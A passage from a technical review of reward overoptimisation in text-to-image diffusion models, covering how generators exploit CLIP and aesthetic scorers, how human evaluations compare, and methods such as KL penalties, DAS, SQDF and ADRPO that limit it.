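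Learned preference models gave better results on the same prompt. The original Stable Diffusion produced a faithful picture of the dishwashing raccoon less than half the time. After Clark and colleagues tuned it on PickScore and HPSv2, with a small contribution from the aesthetic score, it almost always did. This run differed from the CLIP run in size and training prompts as well as reward, so the comparison isn't controlled. It does show that the generator could learn to draw the scene without the decline in quality seen with the CLIP reward.

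A decline isn't inevitable with CLIP similarity either. With Fan and colleagues' own method, CLIP similarity and the held-out aesthetic score rose together, while RAFT removed most of the images' variety with almost no gain. The outcome evidently depends on the generator, the method and the length of the run as well as the reward.

Two other experiments rewarded a diffusion model when another network recognised something in its images. Clark and colleagues tuned a generator so that a network trained to name objects would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures, which were enough to get the label. In the second experiment, the reward came from an object detector that scored strawberries in images of "a bowl of fruit". The bowls filled with more and more strawberries, because the reward added up the scores of all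 the strawberries detected.

Neither experiment used CLIP similarity, but both suggest what to look for in experiments that do. Cosine similarity has no separate term for whether an object is complete, whether it appears only once, or whether the raccoon is washing anything. The reward rises if a stronger texture or a second sink brings the image's embedding closer to the prompt's.

### "Sixx ttutttas"

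Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion on prompts that asked for a specific number of animals, and it learned to write something resembling the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. The best-known example is a picture of eight turtles with "sixx ttutttas" written above them.

The reward in that run was not CLIP similarity. LLaVA, a language model that also takes images as input, wrote a short description of each picture. A second program, BERTScore, then compared the description with the prompt. It represents each word or piece of a word as a vector that reflects its context, and the version used here, called recall, is

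recall = (1/m) × Σ_i max_j (u_i · v_j)

where u_1 to u_m are the vectors for the prompt and v_j those for the description. For each word in the prompt, BERTScore looks for the closest match anywhere in the description and averages these matches. If LLaVA reads the writing and describes the picture as "six turtles", both words of the prompt find a match, and the reward is high whatever the picture shows. Since recall only asks whether the prompt's words have a match, a description that also mentions some strange lettering costs little or nothing.

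This is still relevant to CLIP, because LLaVA processes images with a CLIP network. Goh's work on typographic attacks had already shown that CLIP responds to written words much as it does to the things they name. The turtle images also show that a diffusion model can find this shortcut during tuning, without anyone designing the attack, even if it spells as poorly as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

They don't show that a CLIP reward leads to the same result. Clark and colleagues mention no writing in the pictures from their CLIP run, but their raccoon prompt gave the generator less reason to produce any. Stable Diffusion could already draw the scene some of the time, so it could earn reward by drawing it more often. With counting prompts, the generator often draws the wrong number of objects, but it can at least approximate the written word for the number, which CLIP can use as a cue. If CLIP rewards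 do produce writing, it should therefore appear first with prompts for things that the generator can't draw reliably but whose names CLIP can read. Newer generators spell much better, so this shortcut would be easier for them. A direct test would tune one of them on CLIP similarity with counting prompts and use a text-recognition program to count the words in its pictures.

The same method with the same kind of vision-language reward led to cheating on one set of prompts but real improvement on another, which described animals doing activities. Before this training, the generator had never succeeded on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues point out that training on such a prompt alone would probably never have improved the results, because there would have been no successful pictures to reward. The results improved because the generator also learned from easier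 prompts.

### Ignoring the prompt and exaggerating it

The two scores reward different shortcuts. A generator can raise its aesthetic score without following the prompt, since a beautiful picture of the wrong animal can score as high as one of the right animal. To raise CLIP similarity, it has to include something that CLIP associates with the prompt, but this can be a texture, a repeated object or perhaps a written word.

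The two scores should also reduce variety in different ways. With the aesthetic score, pictures for different prompts can become alike because they all move towards the same w. With CLIP similarity, each prompt has its own target, so pictures for "a wolf" and "a toaster" should stay distinct, while pictures from different seeds of the same prompt should become more alike. These predictions follow from the formulas, but confirming them would require tuning runs that measure both kinds of variety for both scores.

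Even when a reward takes the prompt into account, the generator may not follow everything in it. After tuning with PickScore, HPSv2 and a little of the aesthetic score, Clark and colleagues' generator sometimes kept the prompt's subject but made a detailed picture when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

Each score can reveal some of the failures caused by maximising the other. If tuning on the aesthetic score makes the requested animal disappear, CLIP similarity should fall. If it only turns every animal into the same kind of drawing, CLIP similarity may hardly change, because a drawn wolf is still recognisable as a wolf. A drop in the aesthetic score may reveal that a CLIP reward is spoiling the images. The aesthetic score is less likely to reveal that the CLIP reward is adding text to them, since LAION included logos in the predictor's training data so that it could rate images with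 text.

Neither score reveals diversity collapse, because each is computed on one picture at a time. A hundred copies of an excellent picture of a wolf have the same average aesthetic score and CLIP similarity as one copy. Detecting the collapse requires comparing the pictures with each other, for instance by averaging the cosine similarity between their embeddings over many pairs, or by looking at a page of them.

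## Whether people prefer the optimised images

The few studies that asked people had mixed results. People judged that images chosen or steered by CLIP similarity matched their captions better, and they found images more attractive when prompts were rewritten to raise both CLIP similarity and the aesthetic score. But they also ranked one steering method above another that had higher CLIP scores. For generators tuned on the aesthetic score, most of the evidence still comes from other automatic scores.

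### CLIP guidance and a reversed ranking

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, compared two ways of steering the same diffusion model towards a caption. One was classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the noise estimates with and without the caption. The other was CLIP guidance, which shifts every denoising step in the direction that raises CLIP similarity:

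shifted mean = μ + s · σ² · ∇(e · p)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the denoising step, s is the strength of the guidance, and the gradient is taken with respect to the image. The generator's weights stay the same, so CLIP similarity acts as a reward for one image at a time. Because ordinary CLIP networks were not trained on half-denoised images, the researchers trained others on noisy images.

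Nichol and colleagues generated images for COCO captions at various guidance strengths. CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance, but two other comparisons, based on automatic measures of realism and variety, favoured classifier-free guidance. They suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples that fool the CLIP network used for evaluation, rather than matching the captions better.

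People saw two images at a time and chose which matched the caption better or which looked more photorealistic. A tie counted as half a win for each image. These choices first determined the best strength for each method, and the final comparison used 1,000 choices for each question. The last two columns convert the Elo ratings into expected wins over unguided images, using 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) for a difference of d points.

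| Method | Elo, photorealism | Elo, caption match | Wins over unguided, photorealism | Wins over unguided, caption match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −88.6 | −106.2 | – | – |
| CLIP guidance | −73.2 | 29.3 | 52% | 69% |
| Classifier-free guidance | 82.7 | 110.9 | 73% | 78% |

People therefore preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance, the reverse of CLIP's ranking. By the same formula, classifier-free guidance would win about 71 percent of comparisons on photorealism and 62 percent on caption match. Compared with no guidance, CLIP guidance had almost no effect on photorealism, but it did make images fit their captions better, so part of the rise in CLIP score was a real improvement.

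The result is consistent with the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it. CLIP could rank the two methods wrongly simply because it measures caption match poorly, even if no patterns in the images inflated its scores. People may also have marked images down for looking unrealistic when asked how well they matched the caption.

### Picking one image out of many

*GLIDE* also tests best-of-n selection indirectly. Nichol and colleagues compared their generator with DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier model, with and without CLIP reranking, which is best-of-n selection by CLIP score. For the reranked sample pictures in the paper, they selected from 256 images. They tested DALL-E at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random its output is.

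| DALL-E images | GLIDE wins, photorealism | GLIDE wins, caption match |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, no reranking | 91% | 83% |
| Temperature 1.0, reranked | 89% | 71% |
| Temperature 0.85, no reranking | 84% | 80% |
| Temperature 0.85, reranked | 87% | 69% |

Reranking DALL-E's images by CLIP similarity cut GLIDE's lead on caption match by 11 or 12 points and hardly changed its lead on photorealism. If Elo ratings describe these choices well, a reranked DALL-E image would beat an unselected one on caption match about 65 percent of the time. Reranking thus improved caption match, which CLIP is supposed to measure, without obviously reducing realism.

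The aesthetic score did worse in a similar test. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and used several scorers to select one image per prompt. People preferred the image selected with PickScore to the one selected with the aesthetic predictor 85.1 percent of the time, and to the one selected with CLIP-H, a larger CLIP network, 71.3 percent of the time. The Elo formula implies that they would prefer the CLIP-H image to the aesthetic predictor's about 70 percent of the time. On ordinary pairs from the same dataset, the accuracy of those two scorers had differed by only 4 percentage points.

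The likely reason is that the aesthetic score ignores the prompt. This seldom matters much when choosing between two images, but a set of 100 may include an attractive picture of something the user didn't ask for. In 90.5 percent of cases, CLIP-H scored PickScore's pick higher than the aesthetic predictor's pick, though some of that agreement is to be expected because PickScore is a retrained CLIP network. Every human comparison here included PickScore's pick, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the aesthetic predictor's pick to a random image.

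### Prompts rewritten for both scores

Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, left the image generator alone and trained a small language model, Promptist, to rewrite the user's prompt. The model first learned to imitate prompts that people had polished by hand. Reinforcement learning then raised this reward:

reward = (s_new − s_old) + min(20 · cos(e, p) − 5.6, 0) − KL penalty

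Promptist's reward has two parts. The first is the gain in aesthetic score over images made from the user's own words, measured with a version of LAION's predictor trained on AVA. The second is a penalty based on the CLIP similarity between the new image and the user's original prompt. It is zero when the cosine is 0.28 or more, and each 0.01 below that subtracts 0.2 points. The reward therefore doesn't encourage the very high similarities that fooling images reach. But one extra aesthetic point offsets the penalty for a cosine of 0.23.

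Xu and colleagues found that a mixture of the aesthetic and CLIP scores predicts people's choices better than either score alone, though much less well than ImageReward.

Hao and colleagues tested Promptist with Stable Diffusion 1.4. These are the averages for 256 prompts by real users, with three images per prompt:

| Prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity to the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|
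| The user's own words | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Polished by a person | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Rewritten after imitation only | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Rewritten after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Hao and colleagues made two images from each original prompt and two from each rewritten one, and three annotators who had no part in the training ranked the two groups by how pleasing they were. The annotators generally preferred the images from the rewritten prompts, though the advantage was smaller over prompts polished by hand. The researchers conclude that the aesthetic score measures quality "to some extent" and that direct human feedback would improve the reward.

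This is the most favourable human result for the aesthetic score as a reward, but most of the improvement may come from imitating human-written prompts, which had already produced 0.68 of the 0.79 points gained before the score was used as a reward. Reinforcement learning contributed more on COCO captions, where it raised the gain in total reward from 0.28 to 0.48. Because the generator never changed, the original Stable Diffusion could make every picture from some prompt. The human result is therefore little evidence of what happens when training changes the generator.

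The annotators also judged how the images looked, not how well they matched the prompt, so their votes don't show whether the drop in CLIP similarity from 0.28 to 0.26 mattered. One of the paper's examples suggests it could have. Promptist extended "The roof is wet from the rain" with terms such as "digital painting", "concept art" and "illustration", so someone who wanted a photo of a wet roof wouldn't get one. Hao and colleagues report that the hand-polished prompts lean towards artwork because most of them name an artist, and that very long rewrites sometimes produced attractive but misleading pictures.

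*NeuroPrompts* (2023), a later prompt rewriter, replaced the two scores with PickScore. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) kept Hao and colleagues' formula, including the 0.28 threshold, and tried to make the rewritten prompts more varied.

### Scorers in place of human labellers

A score can also influence training by deciding which of two images counts as the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. With x_w for the preferred image and x_l for the other, its loss is

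loss = −log σ( β [ log(p_θ(x_w)/p_ref(x_w)) − log(p_θ(x_l)/p_ref(x_l)) ] )

Here p_θ is the probability under the model being trained, and p_ref is the probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred image gains probability relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Diffusion-DPO, the version for diffusion models, uses denoising errors instead because the probability of a finished image is too hard to compute.

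The labels normally come from people, but Diffusion-DPO's developers also tried automatic scorers as labellers. In one respect this is milder than optimising the score directly, because DPO uses only which image in a pair scored higher, so an absurdly high score has no more influence than a slightly higher one. And if the pairs come from a fixed collection, the scorer never scores the strange images that a tuned generator might produce.

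The quality of the labels still limits what the model can learn. On the ImageReward test, the aesthetic score matched 57.4 percent of human choices, and a second annotator matched 65.3 percent. If the mismatches were random, a developer could make up for the weaker labels with about four times as many pairs, because (0.653 − 0.5)²/(0.574 − 0.5)² is about 4.3. But more pairs don't correct systematic errors. If the scorer always gives higher scores to soft backgrounds, the generator will learn to make them however many labels are used.

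*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by combining a limited set of human labels with many cheap AI labels and correcting for the bias and noise in the AI labels. *D-Fusion* (2025) instead uses CLIP in place of people to score how well an image fits its prompt. The process can then be repeated, with the tuned model generating new pairs and CLIP labelling them. However, this removes the protection of a fixed collection, because from the second round on, CLIP scores images from a model that has already learned from its labels.

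### What studies from 2025 and 2026 measured

Most recent human comparisons don't directly test whether people prefer the optimised images to the original model's. In *ROCM*, Shekhar and Zhang (2025) tuned a consistency model, a fast relative of diffusion models that needed only 8 steps, on each of four rewards, including CLIPScore and the aesthetic score. They report that their method matched or beat policy-gradient methods, which include DDPO, on both automatic scores and human evaluation. Because this evaluation compared tuned models with each other, it doesn't show whether any of them improved on the original.

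*AccelAes* (2026) reports a study done after its reviewers asked whether people could see the gains or only the metrics showed them. Fifteen annotators answered four questions about each of 60 pairs of images, with left and right in random order. They preferred the new method's images to those of the unmodified generator, but the difference on prompt match didn't reach the same level of statistical significance as the others. The method speeds up generation and improves the images' looks without any training, so the study doesn't test either score as a training reward. The statistics also treat the votes as independent, but 15 people looking at the same pair will often agree for the same reason, so the 3,600 answers contain less information than 3,600 independent ones would.

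Shen and colleagues compared FLUX's images before and after tuning, but they used HPSv2.1 as the reward rather than an aesthetic predictor or plain CLIP similarity. Annotators rated slightly fewer of the images excellent after tuning.

Papers that use the aesthetic score as the reward often measure success with automatic scores too. Black and colleagues report only automatic scores and sample pictures, with no human comparison for any of their rewards. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) raised the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 5.95 to 7.60 on animal prompts, compared with 7.06 for DDPO, but the test used the same scorer and prompts as the training. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) trains on the aesthetic score and PickScore, and its three measures of human preference and aesthetic impression are those two scores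 and ImageReward.

### How far a held-out score can be trusted

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues, shows how a held-out score can mislead when it replaces human judges. In January 2026 they reported tuning Janus-Pro with one reward at a time or two together. Janus-Pro builds images from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise. The three rewards were an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present, a language model trained to judge whether an image fits its prompt, and HPS.

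Training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score, but the object detector and the language model gave lower and lower scores for composition and consistency with the prompt. The pictures became vivid and oversaturated. The aesthetic score would have shown only improvement if it had been the only held-out check. Training on the detector or the language model lowered both HPS and the aesthetic score. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier gains but didn't remove the unnatural colours.

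Under every reward, the images contained structural defects such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether scorers detect such defects, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, in which people had judged one image free of defects and the other defective. A scorer is correct if it gives the defect-free image the higher score, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

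| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Defective image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Prompt-checking language model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

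The aesthetic score was right in fewer than half of the 202 pairs, and random guessing would give a result that far from 101 less than 5 percent of the time. The two images in a pair also differ in other ways, and the defective one may have had better colours or lighting, so this doesn't mean that the predictor rewards defects themselves. The result does show that a visible defect has little effect on the score compared with such differences.

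People judged only these pairs, not the output of the tuned generators. For that, Hong and colleagues relied on AI judges, including GPT-4o, whose ratings complicate the story. These are its ratings before and after tuning on HPS, for the versions of Janus-Pro with one and seven billion parameters:

| Rating by GPT-4o | 1B, before | 1B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the prompt | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
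| Realism | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The smaller model improved in every respect by this measure, although its object detector score had fallen. The larger model's images became prettier but less realistic. Perhaps a weak generator has so much room for improvement that even a flawed reward helps it. Only human raters could settle whether the detector's score or GPT-4o's was more accurate for the smaller model.

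### Why scorers can be wrong together

HPS and the aesthetic predictor both start from CLIP networks, so they can share CLIP's mistakes. For example, if a texture shifts the embedding toward those of popular pictures, both scores may rise.

A held-out score can rise even when people would see no improvement, if its errors are correlated with those of the score used for optimisation. Suppose that two scores each equal the quality people would see plus an error, and that quality and both errors have a standard deviation of 1 among a generator's images. Keeping the best of 16 images by the first score raises that score by about 2.5 points and the quality by about 1.25. If the errors are unrelated, the second score also rises by about 1.25, which matches the true gain. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second score rises by about 1.9 and overstates the gain by half. With the same correlation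 but no differences in quality among the images, the second score still rises by about 0.9.

*GLIDE* suggests that scoring images with a different CLIP network isn't enough to avoid this. Nichol and colleagues guided their images with a large CLIP network trained on noisy pictures and scored them with a smaller public one. The CLIP-guided images still scored higher, but people still preferred the others.

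A shared basis in CLIP doesn't explain everything, though. PickScore is also a retrained CLIP network, but it didn't rise consistently when Hong and colleagues trained on HPS. MANIQA, which isn't based on CLIP, did worst on the defective images. HPS and the aesthetic predictor may rise together because the people who supplied their training data shared a taste for vivid colours, rather than because the models share a technical flaw.

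Held-out scores can also reveal overoptimisation. When Black and colleagues optimised for ImageReward, the falling aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" was a sign of it. ImageReward is built on BLIP rather than CLIP and takes the prompt into account, which the aesthetic score doesn't, so these two scores are less likely to share errors than HPS and the aesthetic score are. But each average in that run covers only 50 images per prompt.

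A fall in a held-out score is a good reason to stop and look at the images, though it may only reflect a harmless change of style. A rise is weaker evidence, especially when the held-out scorer and the reward model both build on CLIP or learned from similar ratings.

### Winning a comparison and satisfying a user

People comparing a tuned generator with the original usually choose between single images, often after a quick look. Choosing the tuned generator's image is better evidence of preference than a higher score, but it doesn't show that users would be happy with the generator over time. None of the human comparisons described here followed the same people through weeks of use.

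After diversity collapse, a tuned generator can clearly win a pairwise test and still be a worse tool, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user's ratings of the original generator's images for one prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tuned generator always produces the same image, which the user rates at 0.8. It wins 79 percent of comparisons between single images. But many people generate several images and keep their favourite. With four images from each generator, the original's best one has an average rating of 1.03, and the tuned generator wins only 39 percent of the time (0.79 to the fourth power).

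A study can miss differences in variety if it asks only about realism and caption match. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, people compared images from DALL·E 2 and GLIDE on photorealism, caption match and diversity. They chose DALL·E 2's images 48.9 percent of the time for photorealism and 45.3 percent for caption match, so GLIDE was about level on the first and slightly ahead on the second. DALL·E 2's main advantage was variety. At the guidance strengths that made GLIDE's images photorealistic, DALL·E 2's images were more varied, with about the same realism and caption match.

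Averages over many raters also hide differences in taste. In *Human Preference Score* (2023), people who tried to predict which of several images a user had picked were right 42.0 percent of the time, compared with 26.1 percent by chance. A generator that produces the majority's favourite style can win most comparisons and still disappoint the same minority every time. A learned preference model may not reveal this, because it can be biased towards the majority's taste. Guo and colleagues found that HPSv3's bias towards clean images was much stronger when the alternative was a deliberately rough photograph than when it was a generated image, probably because generated images look polished even when the prompt asks for flaws.

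To measure lasting satisfaction, researchers would have to give people both versions of a generator for their own work, without telling them which is which, and record over several weeks which images participants keep and which version they return to.

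## Methods that limit overoptimisation

Developers can limit overoptimisation by keeping the tuned generator close to the original model, or by changing the reward so that it gives its highest scores to better pictures. Staying close to the original works even when nobody knows what is wrong with the reward, but it also limits real improvement. Most of the evidence for either approach comes from other automatic scores rather than human judgements.

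### Stopping early or shrinking the change

Early stopping means keeping a version of the generator from partway through training, usually the last one before a held-out score or the sample pictures get worse. It requires no extra training, but it is easy to stop too late. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, compared several ways of raising the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 animal prompts. For DDPO and DRaFT, they used the last version saved before they judged that overoptimisation began. By then, the average ImageReward had fallen from 0.90 to 0.27 with DDPO and to 0.19 with DRaFT. The three DDPO runs also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 1.01, so a stopping point that suits one run may be too late for another.

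Developers who tune with LoRA can instead shrink the added matrix, ΔW, after training and leave the original weights, W₀, as they are:

W = W₀ + s · ΔW

One way to limit overoptimisation is to multiply the change that fine-tuning made to the generator's weights by a factor s, where 0 gives the original generator and 1 gives the fully tuned one. Developers can try many values of s after a single training run, whereas early stopping requires versions saved during training. But halving the change in the weights doesn't necessarily halve the change in the images, and scaling shrinks useful and harmful changes alike. Developers still have to choose s by checking images or a held-out score.

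When a program optimises the starting noise instead of the generator, it can penalise noise that random sampling would almost never produce. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024), such a penalty hardly slowed the rise in the aesthetic score. It also prevented the drop in HPS and PickScore that occurred without it.

### What a KL penalty aims for

A KL penalty builds the limit into the training objective. Write p(x) for the probability that the original generator makes image x for a given prompt, and q(x) for the tuned generator's probability. The KL divergence between them is

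KL(q‖p) = average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images from q

It is zero if the two generators are identical and grows as the tuned one favours images that were rare before. Training then tries to maximise

J(q) = average of r(x) over images from q − β · KL(q‖p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q has a simple form:

q*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve it for the reward, which gives r(x) = β[log q*(x) − log p(x) + log Z]. Substituting this into J cancels log p(x) and leaves

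J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q‖q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q = q*, so q* is the optimum.

Suppose that a generator makes only two images for a prompt. One is an ordinary picture with a score of 5.5, which appears 99 percent of the time. The other is a strange picture with a score of 7.5, which appears 1 percent of the time. The formula gives these results:

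| β | Share of the strange picture | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 1% | 5.52 |
| 2 | 3% | 5.55 |
| 1 | 7% | 5.64 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 6.21 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 7.44 |
| No penalty | 100% | 7.50 |

The two pictures become equally common when β equals the difference in score divided by log(0.99/0.01), or about 0.44. Near that value, a small change in β can change which picture the generator usually makes, so developers have to find a good value by experiment. A picture that originally appeared once in a million attempts would become more common than the ordinary one only if β fell below about 0.14. The penalty therefore protects best against pictures that the original generator almost never makes.

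The formula doesn't account for why the strange picture scores 7.5, so the penalty is the same whether the picture is a masterpiece or exploits a flaw in the scorer.

The KL divergence also rises quickly as the average score increases. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimum raises the average by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. Raising the average by k standard deviations gives a KL divergence of k²/2. For the prompt "wolf", the results of Black and colleagues implied a standard deviation of about 0.21. An increase of half a point would then give a KL divergence of 2.8, making a typical image from the tuned generator about 17 times as likely as it was before tuning. For a whole point, the divergence is 11.3 and the factor is about 80,000. Real scores may not follow a normal distribution so far from the average, but the calculation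 shows why large gains in the aesthetic score usually take a generator far from its original output.

### Sampling from the optimum

In principle, the optimum keeps every kind of picture that the original generator made and changes only their proportions, but a tuned generator can still lose some kinds in training. *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) attributes this loss to the direction of the divergence. Maximising J amounts to minimising KL(q‖q*), which averages over the tuned generator's own images. Suppose that half of q* is wolves in snow and half is wolves in forests. A generator that makes only the snow pictures has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, a mild penalty for losing half of the pictures. Once it stops making forest pictures, it also gets no further feedback on their scores.

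Kim and colleagues' method, diffusion alignment as sampling (DAS), leaves the weights alone and tries to draw images from q* directly. It denoises several candidates for a prompt in parallel. At each step, it

1. moves each candidate slightly in the direction that should raise its score, and adds noise
2. estimates the finished picture in one jump and scores the estimate
3. computes how likely the original generator was to take the same step
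4. copies the candidates that do well on both counts and drops those that do badly.

The weight that decides how often a candidate is copied is

weight = [p(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp(λ_{t−1} r̂(x_{t−1})/β)] / [m(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp(λ_t r̂(x_t)/β)]

Here p is the step's probability under the original generator, m is its probability under the shifted sampler, and r̂ is the score of the estimated picture. Dividing by m corrects for the shift, so a candidate gains no advantage just because the sampler pushed it towards a high score. The factor λ rises from 0 to 1 during denoising because early estimates of the finished picture are poor. Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the results approach q* as the number of candidates grows. Older methods of this type typically need thousands of candidates, but gradually raising λ lets DAS work with far fewer.

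This extra work recurs for every picture a user requests, so Lee and colleagues use a similar search only to produce training images. Their method, DAV, alternates between using the current generator to search for varied, high-scoring images and training the generator to reproduce them. The training step minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(q*‖q), which averages over the images from the search. If the search finds wolves in forests and the generator never makes them, this divergence is infinite, so the generator can't simply drop them. A variant, DAV-KL, adds a penalty for moving away from the original generator.

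Lee and colleagues tested all of these methods on the aesthetic score. They measured variety as the average LPIPS distance between images. A higher ImageReward score suggests that the images better fit the prompt and people's preferences.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Variety | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
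| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with search at generation | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

DRaFT and DAS reached the same aesthetic score, so they make the fairest comparison. DAS kept all of the original variety and raised ImageReward, while DRaFT lost much of its variety and much of its ImageReward score. Aesthetic scores can therefore reach at least about 7.2 without a collapse in variety. Above that, even the best methods lost variety. TDPO, which Zhang and colleagues designed to prevent overoptimisation, produced the least varied images of all.

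Kim and colleagues also report gains when the program can query the scorer only a limited number of times. In that setting, DAS improved both the target score and scores it hadn't optimised by up to 20 percent, while the other methods lowered the unoptimised scores.

These comparisons don't show whether people would prefer the pictures. An aesthetic score of 9.18 is far above those of nearly all web images, and an ImageReward close to the original's doesn't mean the pictures look good. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) points out that methods that search among pixels or compressed images can raise a reward through noise patterns that mean nothing to a viewer. It proposes instead to adjust the embedding of the empty prompt, which the sampler uses for guidance.

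### Why the same penalty gives different results

KL-penalised training doesn't need to compute the probability of a finished picture. At each denoising step, the tuned and original generators both draw from normal distributions with the same spread σ_t, and the divergence between them is

KL at step t = |μ_θ − μ_ref|² / (2σ_t²)

where μ_θ and μ_ref are the two means. Adding this up over all steps gives the divergence between whole paths from noise to picture. That is never smaller than the divergence between the finished pictures, so the penalty errs on the strict side.

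Kang and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind doesn't prevent overoptimisation by itself. In their experiment with a limited number of aesthetic scores, every method had such a penalty, but only their method, SQDF, kept a high ImageReward. SQDF's images were also more varied. They scored 0.53 to 0.54 on DreamSim, a neural measure of how different images look, compared with 0.44 for PPO and 0.24 to 0.32 for the two methods that backpropagated through a learned copy of the scorer.

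If all the methods had used the same reward and the same penalty strength β and had reached the optimum, they would have produced the same generator. The differences must come from β, errors in the learned scorers or training that fell short of the optimum. Kang and colleagues tested the effect of β by adding KL penalties of various strengths to DDPO and DRaFT. At most strengths, SQDF still had a better combination of reward, prompt fidelity and variety.

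SQDF trains each denoising step separately, with the loss

loss = −γ^(t−1) · r(f(x_{t−1})) + β · KL at step t

Here f is a consistency model, a network trained to turn a noisy image into a clean one in a single step. This lets SQDF score an estimate of the finished image without sending the gradient back through all the remaining steps. The factor γ is less than 1, so the reward has little weight in the noisiest steps, where the estimate is worst. SQDF also stores earlier images, especially rare and high-scoring ones, and trains on them again.

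Kang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Without the discount γ, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but prompt fidelity and variety dropped sharply. Removing either of the other two parts had a less obvious effect.

| Version | Aesthetic score | Variety (DreamSim) | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SQDF | 7.87 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Without stored images | 8.06 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
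| Without the consistency model | 7.10 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Higher scores always came with lower variety. Changing the training length or the value of β might have had much the same effect as removing either part. SQDF, like DAV, was checked using other automatic scores.

### A penalty that depends on the image

Fan and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is too strict for good images and too loose for bad ones. Their method, ADRPO, gives each image its own penalty weight:

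penalty weight = β₀ − A

A is the image's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. Fan and colleagues set β₀ to 1 and limited A to between −1 and 1, so the penalty's weight ranges from 2 for the worst images to 0 for the best. The penalty is the squared difference between the velocities that the tuned and original generators predict, since Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching. It serves the same purpose as a KL penalty but measures a different distance.

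With CLIP similarity as the reward, their results were as follows. They measured variety by the distance between CLIP embeddings.

| Generator | CLIP similarity | Variety | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.293 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 0.97 |
| DPO | 0.313 | 4.78 | 5.82 | 1.48 |
| Reward weighting with a fixed penalty | 0.314 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 1.22 |
| ADRPO | 0.330 | 5.13 | 6.27 | 1.61 |

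The fixed penalty didn't prevent a loss of variety or a fall in the aesthetic score. ADRPO avoided both, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive penalty, because ADRPO also trains the generator away from bad images, which reward weighting can't do. The comparison also measures variety with CLIP, and training on CLIP similarity could move embeddings apart without making the pictures look more different.

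ADRPO's design also carries a risk, because it removes the penalty from the images that score highest above their prompt's average. If an image scores well because of a flaw in CLIP, the penalty that should keep it close to the original generator's output is missing. The good results suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale in these runs, in which average CLIP similarity stayed close to that of a good photo and its caption. The adaptive weight could worsen overoptimisation at cosine similarities of 0.5, where images made to fool CLIP are found. Fan and colleagues report only automatic scores and sample pictures, which don't show how often people would prefer the new images.

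### Adding rewards together

Combining the aesthetic score with CLIP similarity seems an obvious way to stop a generator from ignoring the prompt. With weights a and c, the sum is

a · (w·e + b) + c · (e·p) = e·(a·w + c·p) + a·b

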